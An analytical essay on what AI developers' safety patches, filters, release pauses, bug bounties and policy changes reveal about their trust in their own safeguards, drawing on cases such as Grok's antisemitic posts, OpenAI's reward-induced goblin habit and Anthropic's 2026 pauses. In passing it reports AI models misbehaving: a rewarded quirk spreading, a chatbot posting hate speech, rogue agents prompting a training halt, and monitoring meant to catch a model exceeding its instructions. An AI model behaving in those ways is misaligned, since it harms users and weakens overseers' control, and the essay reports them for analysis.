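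A patch can also stay in place without working well. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a part of Common Sense Media partly funded by AI companies, tested the teenage version of ChatGPT before and after its launch in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations. OpenAI's continued use of the alerts may be good evidence that it worries about these users, but it doesn't show that they are adequately protected.

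### Waiting for the next model

In the case with the best-documented cause, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from late 2025. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 that November. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy". When training this personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors containing creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to the model's ordinary style, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers as training examples.

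OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a written instruction to Codex, its coding agent, that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* called the instruction "weirdly emphatic".

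The goblin instruction is evidence that OpenAI knew of a particular defect in one model, not that it doubted its training in general. A model trained entirely after the repair shouldn't need the instruction. If a later version of Codex still has it, either the repair fell short or somebody copied the old text. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, so users could find out which by making the same change to a later model, as a layer-off test, and counting how often it mentions goblins. It is unclear whether the lines remain in use with later models, but they might well, because an unnecessary sentence about goblins does no harm.

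xAI had a much worse failure in July 2025, when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and praised Hitler. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that xAI had told Grok the weekend before not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI itself blamed a code update that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company paused Grok's replies, deleted the old code and promised to publish the new instructions. xAI also said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

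Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote on 12 July that several hours of work on Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's message, had not solved the problem. In the post, which Maginative reproduces, Musk said there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" and that the next foundation model should be much better. If Musk was right, the old instructions were not the whole cause, and deleting them was a patch rather than a repair. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had made a similar point days earlier in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, though Ringer was assuming that the posts came from an early release of Grok 4. Ringer thought that a real fix would probably need retraining, and that filters and new instructions were only "Band-Aids".

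Musk's post is far better evidence of doubt than the filter is, because even a company with complete faith in its model would want to screen for hate speech after a week like that. It is unclear whether xAI still runs the filter. If it does, that may be only because nobody wants to be responsible for removing it.

### A crude tool that had nothing to do with doubt

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code behind Claude Code, its coding assistant. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that developers found the program searches users' messages for swear words and phrases such as "this sucks", and apparently records that the user is unhappy. The program searches with regular expressions, a fixed-pattern text search that Anthropic had named in 2025 as a possible response to easy jailbreaks. Someone who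 knew that might take the leaked code as a sign that Anthropic doesn't trust its own models to recognise an angry customer.

Alex Kim, an independent developer who examined the code in *The Claude Code Source Leak*, has a more mundane explanation, which is cost. Kim told Scientific American that matching patterns is practically free, whereas having a language model read every message would be expensive for a product with so many users. This is a guess about motive, since Kim is an outsider and Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, but it is a convincing one. According to Kim, the result only lets Anthropic see whether a new release annoys people more than the last one did, and doesn't change how Claude responds.

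A detector that misses most angry messages can still track changes in their number, as long as it catches the same share every month. If it catches one in five, and angry messages rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a day, its count rises from 200 to 300, which is the same 50 per cent increase. The patterns could therefore stay in Claude Code for ten years without showing anything about Anthropic's confidence in its models.

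### How much does a long life show?

A patch may stay in place because the company distrusts its repair or because it has forgotten the patch. Outsiders can't tell which from the patch's age alone, but its age can help if they also know how often the company reviews such patches. Suppose a patch is still in place after eight years. The company may never have trusted the repair, or the repair may have been good enough after the first year and the patch remains only because nobody has looked at it since.

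If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody reviews the patch, the chance that nobody reviews it for seven years is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. An outsider who initially thought distrust and forgetting equally likely explanations should then put distrust at about 68 per cent. If the chance of a review is 50 per cent a year, a forgotten patch would last that long less than 1 per cent of the time, and the outsider should put distrust at about 99 per cent. The patch's survival can therefore be weak or nearly conclusive evidence of distrust, depending on how likely a review was.

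Outsiders rarely see a company's reviews, but they can sometimes see that a patch has changed.

| Patch | Dates supported by evidence | Sign that somebody reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's missing gorilla label | 2015 to May 2023 | Uncertain |
| Bing Chat's turn limit | From 17 February 2023; looser by 21 February | Microsoft raised the limit |
| ChatGPT's name filter | April 2023 to December 2024 | OpenAI unblocked one name |
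| ChatGPT's break reminders | August 2025 to October 2026 | OpenAI expanded them for teenagers |
| Codex's goblin instruction | April 2026 | OpenAI explained it and showed how to remove it |
| Grok's filter on posts | July 2025 | None known |

It is uncertain whether Google's patch stayed in place through simple neglect, because the sources leave unclear when Google blocked the labels for other primates. PhoneArena's 2015 report mentions only the gorilla tag. If the chimpanzee and monkey labels still worked then, someone at Google later widened the block, so it can't have been simple neglect. But according to the Museum of Failure, Google blocked several of these words in its original response, in which case it may not have changed the list since.

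Internal records would settle most of these cases. If a patch has a named owner and an expiry date that the company keeps extending, the company has decided to keep it. Test results would show why. If the company switched the patch off in a trial and the old failure came back, it had good reason not to trust the repair. If the failure didn't come back and the patch stayed anyway, the company was either guarding against a very harmful accident, as Google may have been, or not paying attention to the results.

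Removing a patch usually shows more than leaving it in place, because everyone can then see how the product behaves without it. If Google had restored the gorilla label in 2020, millions of users would have tested its image recognition every day. But a company may remove a patch because customers hate it, or replace it with a filter that outsiders can't see.

### Famous patches are a poor sample

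Long-lived patches are overrepresented among those found in a finished product. Suppose a company adds ten patches a month, of which nine last a month and one lasts five years. After five years, the product will contain nine short-lived patches and 60 long-lived ones at any given time. Long-lived patches will then make up 87 per cent of those in the product, although they are only 10 per cent of those the company adds.

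Fame makes this worse. People remember the gorilla label because it was so offensive. A company has the most to lose by repeating errors that people remember, so it will tend to keep its best-known patches longest. Journalists also have an obvious story when a patch is still there on an anniversary of the error, but they rarely notice when a company quietly drops an obscure one.

A fairer method would be to record every patch when a company adds it and follow it until it disappears. Anthropic makes this partly possible by publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps, including old versions. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) observes that such a prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do wrong. In April 2026, Willison noticed that Anthropic had dropped an instruction about emotes and actions in asterisks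 between versions 4.6 and 4.7, presumably because the new model no longer had the habit.

Claude Code's system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 in version 2.0, and some of the old quick fixes seem to have moved into the model's training, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). Other rules became gentler. An order to answer in fewer than four lines became a remark that a concise answer is generally that short.

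These are readers' guesses about why Anthropic made the changes, and it may have cut some lines only because they made a newer model too terse. But they suggest that many ordinary patches last for about one model generation, which the gorilla case would not lead anyone to expect. Anthropic also keeps adding new patches. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic added firm instructions against reproducing lyrics. Counting how many lines of each prompt survive into the next would give a removal rate for ordinary patches, but only for the Claude apps, because Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code.

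## Is withholding a model stronger evidence than adding a filter?

Adding a line to a system prompt costs a company almost nothing, which is much of why old patches are so hard to interpret. Refusing to sell a finished model is more expensive. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A company that fully trusted those classifiers would have little reason to give up the sales.

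### What makes an action informative

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) by asking how employers who can't observe ability might infer it from education. In his simplest example, less able workers produce 1 unit of output, more able workers produce 2, and schooling teaches nothing useful. An amount of schooling *y* costs less able workers *y* but costs more able workers only *y*/2, because they find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who gets that schooling ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is less than the 1 they would get without it if *y*\* is above 1. A more able worker ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only more able workers get the schooling, so employers can use it to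 identify them.

The expense alone doesn't do this. If schooling cost both groups *y*, they would face the same choice and the degree would show nothing.

AI developers differ in how much they expect to gain from a precaution. Suppose holding back a model for eight weeks would cost a developer $400 million in lost profit, and serious misuse would cost it $10 billion. A developer that puts the chance of such misuse in those eight weeks at 1 per cent expects to save only $100 million by waiting, so it releases the model. One that puts the chance at 10 per cent expects to save $1 billion, so it waits. An outsider who sees a developer wait can therefore conclude, by the cost-loss rule, that it puts the chance above 4 per cent. Both developers would buy a $1 million filter that prevents a twentieth of the loss, so seeing a developer buy the filter wouldn't help the outsider tell which estimate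 it held.

A company can also signal confidence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) analyses how buyers can learn about quality from what a seller will guarantee. Suppose a washing machine costs $500 to repair, and 2 per cent of one maker's machines break down, compared with 30 per cent of another's. A free-repair warranty costs the first maker an average of $10 a machine and the second $150. If buyers pay $50 extra for a machine with a warranty, only the first maker will want to offer one.

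Grossman also considered sellers who say nothing. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best one will do so, the next best will do the same to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and so on until buyers assume that a silent seller has the worst product. This argument doesn't apply well to AI safeguards, because a developer with an excellent classifier may still keep the details secret to avoid helping attackers.

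### Four things Anthropic held back

Amodei announced the release pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that mostly proposes legislation. The essay also covers three other steps, which Anthropic took for different reasons.

| Step | What Anthropic held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the required standard |
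| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Training delay | Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model, from November to January | Security of the weights and quality of alignment |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research for its first 14 days | A first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI |

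Some press reports treated these steps as one. Johnson describes the six weeks as time to strengthen safeguards before a public release, but the six weeks apply to pretraining. Amodei gave no length for the release pause.

The release pause is the best evidence of doubt among the four, because Anthropic gave something up and named the safeguard it was worried about. Without that explanation, outsiders would have had to guess whether the problem was the classifiers, the refusals or a shortage of computing power.

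The required standard rises with a model's abilities, so a classifier that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. Amodei didn't write that the classifiers had become worse. Anthropic left its existing models on sale, including Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It presumably still considered their safeguards adequate. The pause therefore shows that Anthropic doubted its classifiers for a particular purpose, partly because the stakes had grown.

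In the quoted explanation, Amodei also doesn't say what the standard was or how far the classifiers fell short of it. Some outside checking may be possible, because Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls "employee-like access".

The limited internal deployment points to a different safeguard, monitoring, which is meant to catch a model that exceeds its instructions. Monitoring matters more than misuse classifiers inside Anthropic because employees are unlikely to ask a model for help with a pathogen. The training delay is harder to interpret, because a developer could raise its standard without losing confidence in its methods. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

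### What did the steps cost?

A pause is informative only to the extent that the company expected to lose by it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei argues that even six weeks is "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The article also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did then.

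Investors did not seem worried. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reports that Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected no "material impacts" on revenue unless Anthropic extended the delays, and thought investors had already allowed for short ones. Anthropic had launched a new flagship model three weeks earlier, so its customers had something new to buy in the meantime.

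Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. The company had gone public only on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion at $83 a share. 정 (2026) reports in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that the rise added about $190 billion to its market value.

If the delays caused that rise, they weren't a sacrifice for shareholders. A share price already reflects the sales investors expect a company to lose, so a rise would mean investors thought the delays were worth more to Anthropic than they cost. Even a developer with complete faith in its classifiers would then have had reason to delay.

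But the delays were only one of several possible explanations. 정 reports one view in the market that the safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic, but also mentions bargain hunting. The shares had fallen below the offer price by 24 November, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, and had traded as low as $73.85. By the last close before the essay, they had already risen back to $91.88. On the same day, the Nasdaq index rose 1.45 per cent, and several cybersecurity companies gained more than 8 per cent after Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Nobody can separate the effect of the delays from these other factors using one day's prices.

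The inference also depends on what Anthropic expected when it made each decision, not on how the market later reacted. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently" paused the releases, so it apparently decided to do so before it could see any reaction to the essay. It may still have expected some credit once the pause became public.

### Six weeks, or two to three days?

The training delay looks like less of a setback given the work Anthropic is still doing. According to Rojas, Amodei said that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, added the delay to its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the result: six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.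 Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Anthropic's next large model may be delayed by most of the six weeks, while the research that will eventually produce dangerous capabilities hardly slows down. The forecast therefore measures how much time the public gains and is only a rough guide to what Anthropic loses, since a company could lose weeks of sales while the public gains almost no time. Still, if the delay barely affects Anthropic's long-run position, a developer with little doubt about its model's alignment could accept it too, so the delay is weaker evidence than "six weeks" suggests.

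The 14-day wait could cause a longer delay overall, even though it sounds shorter. It applies to every model that advances the frontier, so the lost time accumulates when each model helps to build the next. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait, which limits the delay because that model is only slightly worse.

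These figures assume Anthropic keeps the wait in place for years, but Amodei calls it an experiment. If the company can drop the rule as soon as it becomes a burden, adopting it sacrifices little and is therefore weak evidence. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 to about 85 kilometres an hour when it should stop the car.

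*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also reassigned dozens of technical staff in recent months to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that make its models more capable, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves received less attention than the six-week pause, but they may be better evidence that Anthropic thinks its safety work is behind. Those people would otherwise be improving the product, and the company can't make up for their absence just by running more experiments in January.

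### Caution or branding?

Amodei's reasons for the steps go beyond any one safeguard. In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. The second essay adds that Anthropic wants to start a "Race to the Top", in which its example pressures rivals to become safer. For example, Amodei says, new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it.

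This account gives outsiders a reason to discount the signal. If responsible practices attract good staff, Anthropic benefits from a pause whatever it thinks of its classifiers. Critics had made a similar charge before the company's stock market debut. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that can improve itself. Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and they numbered more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the debut, and that a former employee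 who had resigned over safety spoke there.

The criticism could explain why Anthropic publicised its delays on 30 November, but it explains the release pause itself less well. A company mainly seeking good publicity would probably have announced the pause when it began, and it could have looked responsible without admitting that its main safeguard against misuse wasn't ready. However, investors and recruits may take such an admission as proof of high standards.

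Some critics accept that the steps are real but think they are far too small. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction, but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei had already argued that a full stop is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This dispute is about how much caution the risks call for, so someone could agree entirely with Lifland and still take the release pause as evidence that Anthropic really distrusted its classifiers.

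A more important problem for the inference is that an outsider can't treat lost sales as a sacrifice without knowing that the company could have made them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but responds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. For example, a company without enough chips to serve a new model would lose little by postponing its launch. There is no evidence that this happened in November.

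### Releasing a model to some people

Developers can also withhold a model from most customers and sell it to a few. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but judged it too good at finding security flaws for general release, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and described its capabilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview.

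This sequence tells us more than most because the capabilities stayed about the same. In April, Anthropic would not release a model this strong to the public, but in June it did, with those safeguards attached. The most likely explanation is that it had come to trust the safeguards enough. It could also have thought that the possible harm had shrunk, if the organisations with early access had used the two months to fix the flaws that the model found. Or waiting might have put it at a greater disadvantage as competitors caught up. Days after the launch, the US government ordered restrictions on Fable. If a government keeps a model off the market, that is evidence of what officials believe about the model, not of the developer's confidence in its safeguards.

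OpenAI released Astra to the public in September but limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. It could still sell the model for nearly everything else, so it gave up much less than it would have by withholding the whole model. The limits are therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI doubted its safeguards. But they are more specific, because they show that OpenAI worried more about its safeguards against hacking than about those for ordinary use, or thought that a failure to prevent hacking would be worse.

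OpenAI offers the restricted abilities to vetted users through trusted access, which also reveals some confidence in its vetting. Suppose 100 attackers use a model and a filter stops 95 of them, but the filter also blocks 10,000 security professionals who need the same help. The company considers checking people's identities and removing the filter for those who pass. If the checks admit one attacker, removing the filter for this group adds at most about one successful attack. If they admit 50, it adds more than 40. A company would be unlikely to offer the scheme if it expected the second result.

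Trusted access shows that the developer relies on its identity checks and has concluded that the filter can't tell attackers from professionals well enough. It doesn't show that the developer doubts the filter can stop attackers, because a filter could catch every attacker and still get in the way of professionals. Continued monitoring of vetted users suggests that the developer doesn't think its identity checks are perfect.

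### Putting money behind a safeguard

A bug bounty is weak evidence of a developer's confidence in its safeguard. The developer pays whenever someone beats the safeguard, much as it would under a warranty, but the sums are too small to reveal much. Anthropic's bounty for its ASL-3 protections paid at most about $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. If researchers found 100 in a year, the company would owe at most about $2.5 million, a negligible amount for a business that has just raised $81 billion. A developer with a terrible classifier would also want the bounty more than one with an excellent classifier, because it would learn about more holes.

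A much larger prize would distinguish developers that trust their safeguards from those that don't. If the prize were $50 million per jailbreak, a developer that expected one jailbreak every ten years would pay an average of $5 million a year, while one that expected ten a year would pay $500 million. Only the first could sensibly offer it. But such a prize would also attract skilled attackers who would otherwise have left the product alone, and it might tempt an employee to leak a weakness to a friend. These are good reasons to keep bounties small, so a small bounty doesn't show that a developer doubts its safeguards.

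An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, is closer to Grossman's warranty. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over the output if they had used the built-in guardrails and content filters. Microsoft therefore stood to lose some money if those filters failed, although it may have relied just as much on its lawyers' view of copyright law. An indemnity for the victims of a jailbroken model would be much stronger evidence, at least for losses the company could afford to pay.

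In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with AI legislation. The nuclear industry, by contrast, asked Congress to cap its liability. Amodei's position is to Anthropic's credit, but it is weak evidence of confidence in the company's safeguards. Anthropic would face this liability under existing law anyway, so supporting it in an essay adds little to what the company could lose.

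### When a company takes back a promise to pause

A developer can also promise to stop if its safeguards aren't ready. It gives up little by promising this if it expects to have good safeguards in time, but a great deal if it doesn't. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the conditions for releasing frontier models. Version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, no longer includes the commitment to pause unilaterally.

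Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe", as Futurism quotes the policy. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the paused developer's safety research would fall behind the models it was meant to protect against.

According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw this as a broken promise. In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz objects that the policy no longer contains any gate that a model must pass before release. Mowshowitz also worries that Anthropic has dropped the preparations that kept it able to pause, and so might not even consider pausing when it mattered.

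Anthropic's removal of the promise doesn't show that it had become less confident in its safeguards, because tougher competition would have been reason enough. Suppose the promise was worth $500 million to the company in trust and recruitment, and being forced to stop would cost it $10 billion. It should keep the promise as long as it thinks the chance of having to stop is below 5 per cent. If competition raises the cost of stopping to $50 billion, it should drop the promise once that chance is above 1 per cent. But a company that was certain its safeguards would always be ready would have had almost nothing to gain by taking the promise back, so Anthropic evidently thought it might one day have to choose between pausing and releasing a model without the protections it had promised.

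Breaking the promise might also have led to a penalty and not just embarrassment, because California's Senate Bill 53 now bound large developers to their published frameworks. Avoiding a penalty is a guess at Anthropic's motive, and the reason the company gave is plausible enough without it.

Anthropic has nevertheless paused since then. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic disclosed a temporary halt to some advanced training after incidents with rogue agents, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own. The release pause followed in November. If the old promise had still been in force, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether Anthropic was acting on its current doubts or obeying a rule from years before. Mowshowitz reads the policy as no longer preventing Anthropic from releasing the models. If so, its decision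 to wait is stronger evidence of what it believed. A voluntary pause also protects the public less than the old promise did, because Anthropic can resume releases whenever it decides that the classifiers are good enough.
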